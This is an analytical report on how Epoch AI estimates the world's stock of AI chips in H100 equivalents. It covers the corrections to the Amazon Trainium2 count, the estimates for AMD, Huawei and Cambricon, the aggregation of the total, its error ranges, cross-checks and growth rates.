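The omission was probably small in August 2026, when Tan said that Broadcom was shipping the v8i ahead of MediaTek's chip, but it will grow as production of the v8t increases. From then on, Broadcom's revenue can give only a minimum number of TPUs, and a full count will require estimating MediaTek's sales, price and margin separately.

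## Estimating the chips of Amazon, AMD, Huawei and Cambricon

Epoch AI had no regular chip revenue figures for Amazon, AMD, Huawei and Cambricon, so it used whatever evidence it could find on each company. It estimated Amazon's chips from two data centers, AMD's from a revenue figure the company had given for one year, Huawei's from other analysts' estimates and Cambricon's from an annual report. A month after the launch, Amazon published its own figure, which showed that Epoch's count of its chips was almost 80% too high.

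### Inferring Amazon's total from two data centers

Amazon rents out its Trainium chips or uses them itself, so Epoch can't estimate their number by dividing sales revenue by price. The largest Trainium customer is Anthropic, which uses two large Project Rainier campuses, one in New Carlisle, Indiana, and one near Canton, Mississippi. Epoch uses satellite images and Amazon's statements to estimate how many chips these campuses hold.

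As You, Somala and Edelman explained in *Data on AI Chip Sales* (2025), the launch estimate had two steps:

1. The two campuses would have about 1.3 million Trainium2 chips by 9 January 2026, including 1 million in New Carlisle.
2. These were about half of all Trainium2 chips, which gives a total of about 2.5 million, with a plausible range of 2 million to 3 million.

The share of one half was a judgment based on conflicting evidence. SemiAnalysis estimated that Anthropic's Trainium capacity in early 2025, before most of the two campuses came online, was already 15% of its year-end level. The research firm Omdia estimated that Amazon had deployed 1.3 million of its own AI chips in 2024, though many were older models. Both estimates suggested that Amazon had many chips outside the two campuses. But Amazon's Trainium2 rental revenue grew by 150% in the third quarter of 2025, just after the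 campuses started up. If rental prices held steady, about 60% of the chips rented that quarter were new.

### Amazon's figure and the correction

In its results of 5 February, Amazon (2026) described Trainium2 as "fully subscribed with 1.4 million chips landed". Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, said "over 1.4 million" on the earnings call, according to Constellation Research's *Amazon sees $200 billion in capex ahead, AWS sales surge 24%*.

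Epoch AI notes that "landed" could mean either delivered or running, and that the figure probably describes early February rather than the end of December. If "landed" means running, the figure leaves out chips that were delivered but not yet installed. If the figure describes February, it includes chips that arrived after the end of the year. Because these errors would partly cancel, Epoch AI uses 1.4 million for the end of 2025 and suggests a margin of about 10%. It made the correction on 23 March 2026.

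The effect on the world total is easy to work out:

- The launch estimate had 2.5 million − 1.4 million = 1.1 million chips too many.
- At about 1.5 Trainium2 chips per H100e, that is roughly 0.7 million H100e.
- This is about 5% of the 15 million announced in January.

Epoch's range was too narrow even for the chipmaker it was least confident about. The true figure was 30% below the range's lower bound.

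### Which assumptions failed

Both steps of the launch estimate seem to have been wrong. The estimate relied partly on Amazon's plan to have 1 million chips online in New Carlisle by the end of 2025. Epoch AI now estimates that about 714,000 were there in late December and about 320,000 more were in Mississippi. Changing one assumption at a time shows how much each contributed to the error.

| | Chips at the two campuses | Their share of all Trainium2 | Total |
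|---|---|---|---|
| Launch estimate | 1.3 million | 52% | 2.5 million |
| With the lower campus count | 1.03 million | 52% | 2.0 million |
| With Amazon's total | 1.03 million | 74% | 1.4 million |

On these figures, the campus count and the assumed share each caused about half of the error. But Amazon also wrote in February that Project Rainier had "500,000+" Trainium2 chips, and it often uses that name for New Carlisle alone. If New Carlisle had only slightly more than 500,000 chips, the two campuses together had about 820,000, or 59% of the total. The assumed share would then have been nearly right, and most of the error would have come from the campus count.

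Epoch still runs a version of the campus model as a cross-check. It assumes that the campuses hold 70% to 85% of Anthropic's Trainium2 chips and that Anthropic uses 60% to 90% of all Trainium2 chips. The result is a total of 1.9 million chips, with an interval of 1.3 million to 2.7 million. Amazon's figure is near the bottom of that interval.

Epoch's timeline for the chips is another sign that the campus count may still be too high. Epoch assigns about 300,000 of the 1.4 million chips to 2024, 450,000 to the first half of 2025 and 650,000 to the second. That makes 750,000 by the middle of 2025, the same number Epoch thinks the two campuses had by then, which would leave no Trainium2 chips for Amazon's other data centers. Either the campuses had fewer chips or Amazon received more of its chips early.

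In early 2025, Morgan Stanley used TSMC's packaging capacity to predict that 1.1 million to 1.4 million Trainium2 chips would be produced that year. Epoch discounted this forecast because it looked like an underestimate, but Epoch's corrected timeline has 1.1 million for 2025, the bottom of Morgan Stanley's range.

### Amazon's other chips

The 1.4 million covers only Trainium2. For the older Trainium1 and Inferentia chips, Epoch AI gives a range of 200,000 to 1 million in 2024. The low figure comes from a SemiAnalysis chart of production, and the high figure comes from subtracting 300,000 Trainium2 chips from Omdia's 1.3 million. The disagreement matters little because the older chips are only about 30% as fast as a Trainium2, so the two counts equal about 40,000 and 200,000 H100e.

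Trainium3 is a bigger omission. Amazon made it generally available in December 2025, but in February Andy Jassy said that it had "just started shipping", according to CRN's *Andy Jassy On AWS' $244B Backlog, Trainium4 And AI Chips Strategy*. Epoch left it out because there was little information about volumes. Amazon's *Trainium3 UltraServers now available* (2025) lists 362 quadrillion 8-bit operations per second for a system of 144 chips. That is about 2,510 trillion per chip, or 1.27 H100e if the rate is dense. Morgan Stanley had forecast about 180,000 Trainium3 chips for 2025, which would be equivalent to about 230,000 H100s. Fewer would have reached data centers by December, because chips are packaged some time before they are delivered.

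Amazon's later announcements have been harder to use. In April 2026 Amazon reported that it had landed more than 2.1 million AI chips in 12 months, over half of them Trainium. So at least 1.05 million were Trainium, but Amazon didn't say which generation. They would equal 0.7 million H100e if all were Trainium2 and 1.3 million if all were Trainium3. Adding them to the earlier 1.4 million would also count many chips twice, since Epoch's timeline already includes roughly 900,000 Trainium2 chips arriving between April and December 2025.

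In July 2026 Amazon (2026) put the annual revenue rate of its chips business at more than $25 billion. Dividing this revenue by the cost of a chip would not give a meaningful chip count, because the revenue includes Graviton processors, which are not AI chips, and because Amazon collects rent on a Trainium chip every quarter that it runs. SemiAnalysis estimates that a Trainium2 costs Amazon about $4,000, so the division would give over 6 million chips. Digital Commerce 360 (2026) reports more than $225 billion in revenue commitments for Trainium, but these cover several years of future use.

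Jassy gave a more useful figure in October, when he said Amazon was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds, as D'Innocenzio reported in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (2026). This comes to about 2.25 million chips a year, including those Amazon buys from Nvidia. That is only 7% more than the 2.1 million landed in the year to April, but computing power could be growing much faster, because a Trainium3 has almost twice the 8-bit speed of a Trainium2.

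Trainium chips may become easier to count if Amazon starts selling them. According to Wallstreetcn, Jassy said in October that Amazon intends to offer Trainium outside its own cloud at the end of 2027.

### Splitting AMD's data center revenue

AMD sells its Instinct chips to many customers, so Instinct revenue would be a good basis for a count if AMD didn't combine it with revenue from its EPYC server processors.

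AMD said that its Instinct revenue exceeded $5 billion in 2024, about 40% of that year's data center revenue of $12.6 billion. It also said that quarterly revenue from the MI300, its main AI chip series at the time, first passed $1 billion between April and June 2024. Epoch AI estimates revenue for the other quarters from these two figures and AMD's statements about its products.

| Quarter | Data center revenue | Instinct share | Instinct revenue |
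|---|---|---|---|
| January to March 2024 | $2.34 billion | 30% | $0.7 billion |
| April to June 2024 | $2.83 billion | 36% | just over $1 billion |
| July to September 2024 | $3.55 billion | 42% | $1.5 billion |
| October to December 2024 | $3.86 billion | 47% | $1.8 billion |
| January to March 2025 | $3.67 billion | 35% to 45% | $1.3 billion to $1.7 billion |
| April to June 2025 | $3.24 billion | 25% to 40% | $0.8 billion to $1.3 billion |
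| July to September 2025 | $4.34 billion | 40% to 53% | $1.7 billion to $2.4 billion |

The split is less certain for 2025 because AMD gave no annual figure to base it on. Epoch lowered the Instinct share for the first half of the year because new US export controls stopped sales of the MI308, a version for China, and demand for the new MI325X was weak. The export controls also led AMD to take an $800 million charge. The share rose again when AMD launched the MI350 series.

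### AMD's prices and product mix

Epoch then divides the revenue by prices from press reports and analysts.

| Chip | Price range |
|---|---|
| MI250X | $8,000 to $12,000 |
| MI300A | $6,000 to $7,500 |
| MI300X | $10,000 to $15,000 |
| MI325X | $10,000 to $20,000 |
| MI350X | $22,000 to $25,000 |
| MI355X | $25,000 to $30,000 |

The MI300A is mainly for scientific computing. AMD supplied about 44,500 of them for the El Capitan supercomputer, mostly in mid-2024, for around $300 million. If the remaining $4.7 billion of 2024 revenue all came from the MI300X, AMD sold between 310,000 and 470,000 MI300X chips. The bank Citi estimated that Microsoft paid about $10,000 per chip, so the count would be near the top of this range if other large buyers got similar prices. The total could be higher, because AMD said only that revenue was more than $5 billion.

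In 2025 the mix of models matters as much as the price. Suppose Instinct revenue from July to September was $2 billion:

- If all of it came from the MI350X at about $23,500, AMD sold 85,000 chips.
- If half came from the MI325X at about $14,100, it sold 113,000 chips, a third more.

For April to June 2025, revenue of $0.8 billion at $20,000 per chip gives 40,000 chips, while $1.3 billion at $10,000 gives 130,000, more than three times as many. Epoch's Monte Carlo simulation produces a narrower range because it rarely draws extreme values for revenue and price in the same run. This is reasonable if the errors are independent. But weak demand for the MI325X could have lowered both its revenue and its price, and then the two errors would partly cancel in the chip count.

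The July 2026 version of Epoch's method covers AMD only up to September 2025. Extending it through 2026 would mean estimating the split with EPYC again, for a period when the newer and more expensive MI350 series was replacing older chips.

### Comparing analysts' counts for Huawei

Huawei's main AI chips in 2024 and 2025 were the Ascend 910B and the faster 910C. For 2024, SemiAnalysis and Bernstein put the number of 910Bs at 450,000, the Chinese news site 36kr at about 400,000, and the *Financial Times* at half of 36kr's figure. Only SemiAnalysis gave a number for the 910C, about 50,000. Epoch AI uses 400,000 910Bs and 50,000 910Cs, which come to about 180,000 H100e, with an interval of 130,000 to 240,000.

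The estimates for 2025 are further apart. The last column of the table uses the middle of Epoch's speed range for each chip, about 0.34 H100e for a 910B and 0.78 for a 910C.

| Source | 910B | 910C | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | 152,000 | 653,000 | 560,000 |
| Bernstein | 350,000 | 350,000 | 390,000 |
| Bloomberg | – | 300,000 | 230,000 for the 910C alone |
| US Commerce Department | 200,000 for both | | 70,000 to 160,000 |
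| Epoch AI | 200,000 | 600,000 | 530,000 |

SemiAnalysis counts only 15% more Huawei chips than Bernstein but over 40% more computing power, because it thinks Huawei moved to the 910C faster. Epoch mostly follows SemiAnalysis, which published far more detail and knows the semiconductor industry well. Epoch's 90% interval for 2025 is 450,000 to 620,000 H100e, so it treats Bernstein's mix of chips as very unlikely. That interval seems too narrow, given that Epoch relies mostly on one firm's account and Huawei publishes no figures.

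Epoch suggests that the Commerce Department's figure of 200,000 could cover only chips made entirely within China's own supply chain. A teardown supports this reading, since it found processor dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix in the 910C (Epoch AI). If most Ascend chips in 2025 contained foreign parts, Huawei could have produced 800,000 even though China could have made only 200,000 by itself.

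### Huawei's output in 2026

Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2026 output from its supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, makes processor dies for Huawei. SemiAnalysis's *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast that SMIC would soon have enough capacity to stop being the bottleneck. HBM is scarcer because Chinese production has only begun to grow and US export controls restrict imports. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks before controls took effect in December 2024, enough for roughly 1 million to 2 million Ascend chips, but Epoch expects this supply to run out in 2026.

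The H100e figures below use about 0.5 for both versions of the new Ascend 950.

| Chip | Memory | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | slower memory that is easier to get | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| 910C | stockpiled HBM and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 880,000 |

Huawei's output would grow by almost 90% from 2025 when counted in chips but by only about 65% in H100e, because the 950 is slower than the 910C at 8-bit arithmetic. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* had already noted, based on Huawei's roadmap, that the company's 2026 chip would be less powerful than its best existing one. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates Huawei's 2026 compute output at about 4% of Nvidia's.

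Half of the 1.5 million estimate doesn't depend on HBM, because the figure of 750,000 for the 950PR comes from a press report of what Huawei planned to ship. Epoch notes that its total matches a *Wall Street Journal* report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million chips, but this is weaker support than it seems, because both reports describe Huawei's own plans.

Another figure roughly matches Epoch's estimate only if dies are mistaken for chips. RCR Wireless' *Huawei to double output of Ascend AI chips* (2025) relays a Bloomberg report that Huawei aimed to make up to 1.6 million dies in 2026. The 910C and the 950 each contain two processor dies, so this would be enough for only about 800,000 of these chips, roughly half of Epoch's estimate.

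### Working from Cambricon's annual report

Cambricon is much smaller than Huawei. Its annual report for 2025 gives the number of units it sold, so Epoch doesn't need to assume a price for Cambricon's AI chip, the Siyuan 590. Epoch only has to separate this chip from the small "edge" chips that Cambricon sells for use in other devices.

1. Cambricon sold 117,436 units of all kinds in 2025, 201.57% more than the year before. That implies about 38,900 in 2024.
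2. About 25,000 of those were Siyuan 590s, which leaves 13,900 edge chips.
3. Edge chips brought in 6.54 million yuan in 2024, or about 471 yuan each.
4. Edge revenue in 2025 was 3.39 million yuan. At the same price, that is about 7,200 chips.
5. Subtracting them leaves about 110,000 Siyuan 590s.

At 0.26 H100e each, these chips are worth about 29,000 H100e.

The weakest number is the 25,000 in the second step. Epoch AI derives it from Cambricon's statement that production grew by 409.84% to 127,673 units in 2025, which implies about 25,000 in 2024. But these figures cover all of Cambricon's products, so some of the 2024 units could have been edge chips. Epoch relies on outside estimates of 25,000 to 26,000 Siyuan 590s for that year. It also finds support in Cambricon's accounts, which show that the largest customer, probably ByteDance, provided 79% of revenue in 2024. ByteDance reportedly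 bought about 20,000 of the chips, or 80% of 25,000.

An error in the 2024 sales figure would hardly change the result for 2025. If Cambricon sold only 20,000 Siyuan 590s in 2024, the same steps give a lower price for edge chips and about 107,600 Siyuan 590s in 2025, 2% fewer. The chip's speed is much less certain than the number sold.

Epoch can also estimate the price of a chip by dividing revenue by the number of chips. Cambricon earned 6.48 billion yuan from AI chips and the servers built around them in 2025, or about 58,800 yuan ($8,500) per chip. That per-chip figure is 26% higher than in 2024. Press reports put the market price at 60,000 to 80,000 yuan, and large customers probably paid less.

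The only figure for 2026 is a target. Bloomberg reported that Cambricon aimed to make 500,000 chips, including up to 300,000 of the Siyuan 590 and its successor, the 690. A shortage of memory may prevent this. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei gets three quarters of the HBM from CXMT, China's largest memory maker, and all the HBM from a smaller company that makes a tenth as much. If Huawei's share is enough for 240,000 chips with 96 gigabytes each, the rest of CXMT's output would supply only about 85,000 Siyuan 590s, which need 80 gigabytes each. Cambricon would also have to compete with Alibaba, Baidu and others for that memory. To reach its target, it would need a large stockpile, smuggled memory or a different kind of memory.

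### Which evidence to trust

A company's own count of delivered chips deserves the most weight, provided it is clear what the company counted. Amazon's one-sentence statement about 1.4 million chips was more informative than months of satellite images. Plans and targets deserve the least weight, as the missing chips in New Carlisle show.

When a company gives no chip count, it helps to find a minimum and a maximum before choosing a central estimate. Data centers provide a minimum, because a company must have at least the chips it has installed. Packaging and memory provide a rough maximum, because every chip needs both. In January 2026 Epoch had both limits for Trainium2. The data center campuses suggested at least 1.3 million chips, and Morgan Stanley's upper figure for 2025, plus Epoch's own estimate of 500,000 for 2024, suggested at most 1.9 million. The true figure was within those limits,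 and Epoch's estimate of 2.5 million was well above the maximum.

Analysts' estimates are useful mainly for showing how much informed people disagree. Analysts often don't publish their models, so when two agree, an outsider can't tell whether they worked independently or heard the same rumor. For Huawei in 2025, the range between Bernstein's and SemiAnalysis's estimates, 390,000 to 560,000 H100e, probably reflects the uncertainty better than Epoch's own interval.

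Revenue is good evidence only when it comes from selling the chips being counted, as AMD's $5 billion does but Amazon's $25 billion does not.

Epoch's count for Cambricon is probably among its most accurate, but Cambricon's sales in 2024 and 2025 totaled only about 35,000 H100e. A 10% error in the Nvidia estimate would be at least 25 times that total.

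## Adding up the world total and checking it

The world total is the sum of Epoch AI's estimates for every chip model in every quarter, converted to H100e. It rose from 15 million in January 2026 to 20 million in May 2026, almost entirely because Epoch added another quarter of sales. Epoch also made large corrections to its estimates for individual makers, but these nearly canceled out.

### From company accounts to one sum

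Nvidia, Broadcom and AMD end their quarters on different dates, so an estimator first has to put their sales on one calendar. Epoch AI assumes that each company sells at a constant rate within a reporting period, and divides the sales according to the number of days in each calendar quarter. The late January 2026 version of the data shows how this works for July to September 2025:

1. The data imply that Nvidia sold about 306,000 B300s in its quarter ending 27 July and 630,000 in the one ending 26 October. Each of these quarters has 91 days.
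2. July to September contains 27 days of the first and 65 days of the second. 306,000 × 27/91 + 630,000 × 65/91 = about 541,000 chips.
3. At 2.53 H100e each, these B300s come to 1.37 million H100e.
4. Nvidia's other chips add 1.01 million, mostly B200s, which brings Nvidia to about 2.37 million.
5. Google adds 0.80 million, Amazon 0.39 million, AMD 0.20 million and Huawei 0.13 million, for a quarterly total of 3.89 million.
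6. Adding the 12.6 million sold up to the end of June gives a stock of about 16.5 million at the end of September.

Dividing sales by days can put chips in the wrong quarter. Epoch's estimate assigns 215,000 B300s to April through June 2025, although Nvidia said its factories switched to the B300 in late July and early August. For Huawei, Epoch divides its annual estimates by four. This doesn't change Huawei's year-end chip total, but dividing by days slightly affects Nvidia's, because one of Nvidia's quarters runs from late October to late January.

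Adding up every row of the late January data gives 18.1 million H100e, but this isn't the stock on any one date. AMD's rows stop in September 2025, Nvidia's on 26 October and Google's on 2 November, while Amazon's and Huawei's run to the end of December. A proper total has to use the same end date for every maker.

### Why the total rose from 15 million to 20 million

The table reconstructs the total by maker, in millions of H100e. The second decimal place is there only so that the columns add up.

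| Maker | 8 January release, sales to September 2025 | Same period, after corrections | Sales to December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 10.66 | 10.66 | 13.62 |
| Google | 2.06 | 2.80 | 3.77 |
| Amazon | 1.49 | 0.89 | 1.11 |
| AMD | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.24 |
| Huawei | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Cambricon | not covered | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Total | 15.81 | 15.98 | 20.49 |

The first column uses the late January data but divides Google's figure by 1.36 to undo the increase that Epoch AI made on 29 January. The second column restores that increase, replaces the launch estimate of Trainium2 with the corrected one, and adds Cambricon.

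The third column adds October to December 2025. Voronoi's *Ranked The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* lists 2.96 million H100e for Nvidia in that quarter, 976,000 for Google, 226,000 for AMD, 221,000 for Amazon and 132,000 for Huawei. These figures almost certainly come from Epoch's database, because they use the same unit and the Huawei figure matches Epoch's.

The added quarter accounts for 4.5 million of the 4.7 million increase. Revisions account for the other 0.2 million, as Google's estimate rose by 0.74 million and Amazon's fell by about 0.60 million. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives similar totals of about 16 million H100e sold by the third quarter of 2025 and about 20 million by the end of the year.

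The reconstruction also suggests that the figure in the January headline was already three months old. The total of 15.8 million at the end of September fits "more than 15 million" better than the roughly 16.9 million that includes October's sales.

### The latest total

The figure of about 20 million H100e for the end of 2025 dates from 20 May 2026. Epoch AI has since added sales data for 2026. It finds that quarterly additions have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If sales grew at that rate from 4.5 million H100e in the last quarter of 2025, buyers added nearly 13 million in the first half of 2026, bringing the total to about 33 million by the end of June.

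The chipmakers' results give a similar figure. Scaling Nvidia's fourth-quarter sales by its compute revenue gives about 7.5 million H100e for the half-year. TPU shipments add about 2.6 million, and the smaller makers add 1.2 million if their sales stayed flat. That brings the stock to about 32 million. Both figures are extrapolations, but they show that 20 million was well out of date by mid-2026.

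### How errors combine

Most of Epoch's intervals span about a factor of two, but those for the best-selling chips are narrower. The interval for B300 sales from July to September 2025 runs from 461,000 to 638,000 chips, a factor of 1.4. The interval for AMD's MI300X in the same quarter runs from 28,000 to 67,000, a factor of 2.4.

The uncertainty of the sum depends on whether the errors are independent. Suppose the estimate for each of four makers is 1 million H100e and is equally likely to be 0.4 million too high or too low. If the errors are independent, there are 16 equally likely combinations.

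| Estimates that are too high | Combinations | Error in the total of 4 million |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1.6 million too high |
| 3 | 4 | 0.8 million too high |
| 2 | 6 | none |
| 1 | 4 | 0.8 million too low |
| 0 | 1 | 1.6 million too low |

In 14 of the 16 cases, the total is wrong by 20% or less, even though each estimate is wrong by 40%. But if all four estimates use the same chip price and that price is too low, all four counts are too high, and the total is wrong by the full 40%.

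If the errors for Nvidia's chip models were independent, the upper end for July to September 2025 would be about 12% above the central estimate. If they all went the same way, it would be 18% above. Nvidia's chips are closer to the second case, since Epoch based the B300's price on the B200's, and an error in the B200's price carries over to the B300's.

Assuming errors of 15% for Nvidia and Amazon, 20% for Huawei, and 25% for Google and AMD gives a rough range for the world total. If the errors were independent, they would combine (as the square root of the sum of their squares) to about 2.3 million H100e, or 11% of the total. If they all went the same way, they would add up to 3.6 million, or 18%, which would put the stock at the end of 2025 between about 17 million and 24 million H100e.

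The error in the Nvidia estimate is about 2 million H100 equivalents in this calculation, so if the makers' errors are independent, even perfect figures for all the other makers would hardly narrow the range for the world total. Better evidence about Blackwell prices would narrow it much more.

Some errors could also affect several makers at once. Epoch relies on SemiAnalysis for some of Nvidia's prices, most of Huawei's 2025 count and the timing of Amazon's deliveries. If SemiAnalysis tended to overestimate production, for example, that could affect the counts for both Huawei and Amazon.

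The two large revisions also show that the total can stay stable despite big errors in its parts. They raised Google's TPU compute by 36% and cut the Trainium2 count by 44%, but the total barely changed because they happened to go in opposite directions. If both had gone in the same direction, the total would have changed by about 1.3 million H100e, or 8%.

### What the total leaves out or overstates

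The table gives rough sizes for the end of 2025, measured against a total of 20.5 million.

| Item | Effect on the total | Likely size (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Other makers of AI chips | too low | 0.4 million to 2.3 million |
| Consumer chips | too low, if they count as AI compute | about 1.5 million on paper |
| Sales before the covered years | too low | under 1 million |
| Retired and failed chips | too high | 0.3 million to 1.2 million |
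| Chips sold but not yet running | too high as a measure of compute in use | 4 million to 8 million |

**Other makers.** Epoch AI thinks that the makers it leaves out probably have less than 10% of the world's AI compute, which would be at most 2.3 million H100e. The ones with known figures come to much less:

- Meta said in March 2026 that it had deployed "hundreds of thousands" of its own MTIA chips. Most are probably older models with a small fraction of an H100's speed. Half a million chips at a fifth of an H100 each would add only 100,000 H100e.
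- Intel aimed to sell 200,000 to 250,000 Gaudi 3 chips in 2025, each roughly equal to an H100 on paper. It probably sold fewer, since it wrote off $361 million of Gaudi-related inventory in the middle of that year.
- Groq told investors to expect $500 million in revenue in 2025, about 0.3% of what Nvidia earned from compute.

Little public information exists about Microsoft's Maia chips or the startups Cerebras and SambaNova. Epoch argues that people would hear more about any other maker that had reached the size of AMD or Trainium. This argument is fair for companies that sell chips but weaker for companies that make chips for their own data centers. Trainium got plenty of attention, and Epoch still overestimated it by almost 80%.

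**Consumer chips.** Nvidia has earned close to 90% of its revenue from data centers in recent years. If its gaming, professional and automotive chips provided as much computing power per dollar as its data center chips, they would add about 1.5 million H100e. Gaming GPUs may provide more per dollar, but most are in separate home computers, which are of little use for training or serving a large model.

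The database leaves out chips sold before 2022. These add up to roughly 0.3 million H100e, based on following the trend in Epoch's February 2025 estimate of Nvidia's chips back to early 2022.

The estimate has no data for Amazon, AMD or Huawei before 2024. Epoch AI says makers other than Nvidia and Google accounted for less than 10% of production in early 2024, but its late January data put them at 25% of the compute sold in the first quarter of that year. Part of the difference comes from spreading Amazon's 2024 chips evenly over the year, even though Trainium2 launched late in 2024. Without Trainium2, the share is still about 18%. If the three makers had also provided 25% of the compute in 2022 and 2023, the missing chips would come to about 0.5 million H100e. This is more than Epoch's figure of less than 10% suggests, but only about 2.5% of the stock at the end of 2025.

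**Retired and failed chips.** Epoch thinks chips typically last three to six years. If every chip lasted exactly three years, those sold in 2022 would have been out of use by the end of 2025, removing only about 0.3 million H100e from the total. Some chips fail earlier, but the compute in the total was only about ten months old on average, so a failure rate of 5% a year would remove about another 0.9 million. Even if every chip sold before 2024 were out of use, the total would fall by only 1.6 million, or 8%.

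**Chips not yet running.** Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million H100e were in operation at the end of 2025 if installation takes one quarter, and about 12 million if it takes two. The cloud company CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installing its hardware took about three months, but by late 2025 this had fallen to "within weeks". That suggests a delay of a quarter or less. However, the time between Nvidia's sale and a working data center can be longer than CoreWeave's installation time, because Nvidia can record a sale before a cloud company has the chips, for example when it sells them to a server maker.

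This delay is the largest of the items and has the most effect on how people should use the total. The 20 million figure counts the chips the industry has bought, while an estimate of the compute AI developers could use at the end of 2025 should start from about 16 million.

### Comparing the total with other evidence

Chip counts published by Nvidia and Amazon set a minimum for the world total. Their Hopper, Blackwell and Trainium2 chips come to about 12.5 million H100e, roughly 70% of Epoch's total for late October 2025. Google's TPUs are the largest part of Epoch's total that no company statement covers.

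#### Databases that share Epoch's sales data

Some figures that look like independent confirmation of Epoch's estimate use the same data. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts global AI compute at 17.1 million H100 equivalents, growing 3.3 times a year, with Nvidia providing over 60%. The growth rate and Nvidia's share match Epoch's, and the total is close to the one Epoch's data give when the October 2025 sales are included.

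Epoch AI also has a database of who owns the chips. In April 2026 Epoch found that this database's total was about 1 million H100e too high, because some of Oracle's chips were also counted in the category for other owners. Correcting the mistake brought the total into line with the sales database. This shows that comparing the two databases can catch bookkeeping errors, but the comparison can't reveal a wrong chip price that affects both. Epoch's estimates of the supply of chip components can't reveal one either, because they start from the sales data.

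#### The survey of data centers

Epoch AI's survey of individual data centers uses more independent evidence. Epoch AI finds sites through news reports and satellite images, then uses the images, building permits and company statements to estimate how much compute each has. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the survey covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of global AI compute in September 2026.

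The 44% can't confirm the world total, because calculating it requires an estimate of that total. The compute found at the sites is more useful because it sets a minimum for the total. Epoch AI later counted 99 sites with a combined capacity of 20.4 gigawatts. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100e in 1.9 gigawatts of data centers. At the same ratio, the 99 sites would hold about 18 million H100e, and newer chips would raise that figure.

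This would rule out a world total far below 18 million for late 2026, but sales had probably passed 30 million by the middle of the year. The survey could therefore detect only a very large overestimate. Its figures for individual sites are also uncertain, and Epoch generally gives each an 80% chance of being within a factor of 1.5 of the true value. A stronger test would need a survey of nearly all sites, or a random sample of the sites this one missed.

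#### The AI 2027 estimate

The best outside comparison comes from a supplement to AI 2027, a scenario of rapid AI progress published in April 2025. The supplement, *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), estimated that the world had about 10 million H100e in March 2025. Epoch's late January data give 9.6 million for the end of March 2025, or about 9.3 million after the Trainium2 correction.

The two agree less well at other dates. Epoch's figures below include the corrections.

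| | Dean | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Produced or sold in 2023 | 2 million | 1.3 million |
| Produced or sold in 2024 | 5 million | 5.2 million |
| Produced or sold in 2025 | 11 million (forecast) | 13.7 million |
| Stock at the end of 2023 | 4 million | 1.6 million |
| Stock at the end of 2024 | 8.5 million | 6.7 million |
| Stock at the end of 2025 | 18 million (forecast) | 20.5 million |

Dean's estimate is partly independent of Epoch's. It came out nine months before Epoch's database. Dean projected production from the capacity of the factories that package chips and make high-bandwidth memory, rather than from chip revenue and prices. But Dean took the rate of improvement in chip efficiency from Epoch and compared the results for individual companies with Epoch's earlier estimates.

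Dean compares chips by total processing performance, the measure used in US export rules. For most chips, this gives the same ratio to the H100 as Epoch's method. Dean also leaves out slower chips, including Nvidia's H20 and Google's TPU v5e, so Epoch's totals would be slightly lower under Dean's definition.

Most of the disagreement about 2023 concerns chips not made by Nvidia. Dean estimated that Nvidia shipped 1.2 million H100e that year, close to Epoch's 1.1 million. Dean assumed that Nvidia had about 60% of the market, which leaves 0.8 million for everyone else, mostly Google. Epoch's data include only 0.2 million for Google and nothing for the other makers. Adding chips from Amazon, AMD and Huawei would close some of the gap, but probably not all of it.

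The rest of the difference in the stock comes from earlier years. Dean's figures imply the world had about 2 million H100e at the end of 2022, while Epoch's data show 0.3 million sold during 2022. Adding another 0.3 million for Nvidia's earlier sales still leaves a gap of well over a million, which older TPUs would have to fill. That seems unlikely, because Epoch estimates all the TPUs sold in 2023 came to only 0.2 million H100e.

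The disagreement about the early stock hardly affects the total for 2025, but it greatly affects estimated growth. The stock slightly more than doubled during 2024 by Dean's figures, but more than quadrupled by Epoch's.

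## How fast global AI compute is growing

In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the AI compute sold each quarter had grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022, doubling every 7 months. In October, it estimated that growth since 2024 had been by a factor of about 2.5 a year, doubling every 9 months. Sales surged in 2023, and only the January estimate includes that year.

### Fitting a growth rate

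Epoch measures growth by fitting a trend to sales in all the quarters. Comparing only the first and last quarters would be simpler, but an unusual quarter at either end could distort the result. When sales grow by the same percentage every quarter, their logarithms fall on a straight line, and the slope of that line gives the growth rate.

The table shows this calculation for seven quarters in the late January 2026 version of the data. The position column gives the number of quarters from the middle of the period.

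| Quarter | Sold (thousand H100e) | Natural log | Position | Position × log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to March 2024 | 925 | 6.83 | −3 | −20.49 |
| April to June 2024 | 1,119 | 7.02 | −2 | −14.04 |
| July to September 2024 | 1,361 | 7.22 | −1 | −7.22 |
| October to December 2024 | 1,903 | 7.55 | 0 | 0 |
| January to March 2025 | 2,718 | 7.91 | 1 | 7.91 |
| April to June 2025 | 3,047 | 8.02 | 2 | 16.04 |
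| July to September 2025 | 3,892 | 8.27 | 3 | 24.80 |

1. The last column adds up to 7.0.
2. The squares of the positions add up to 9 + 4 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 4 + 9 = 28.
3. The slope of the best-fitting line is 7.0 ÷ 28 = 0.25 per quarter.
4. A year has four quarters, so the annual growth factor is e^(4 × 0.25), or about 2.7.

The growth factor then gives the doubling time:

Doubling time in months = 12 × ln 2 ÷ ln(annual growth factor)

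- At 3.3 times a year, it is 12 × 0.693 ÷ 1.194 = 7.0 months.
- At 2.5 times a year, it is 12 × 0.693 ÷ 0.916 = 9.1 months.

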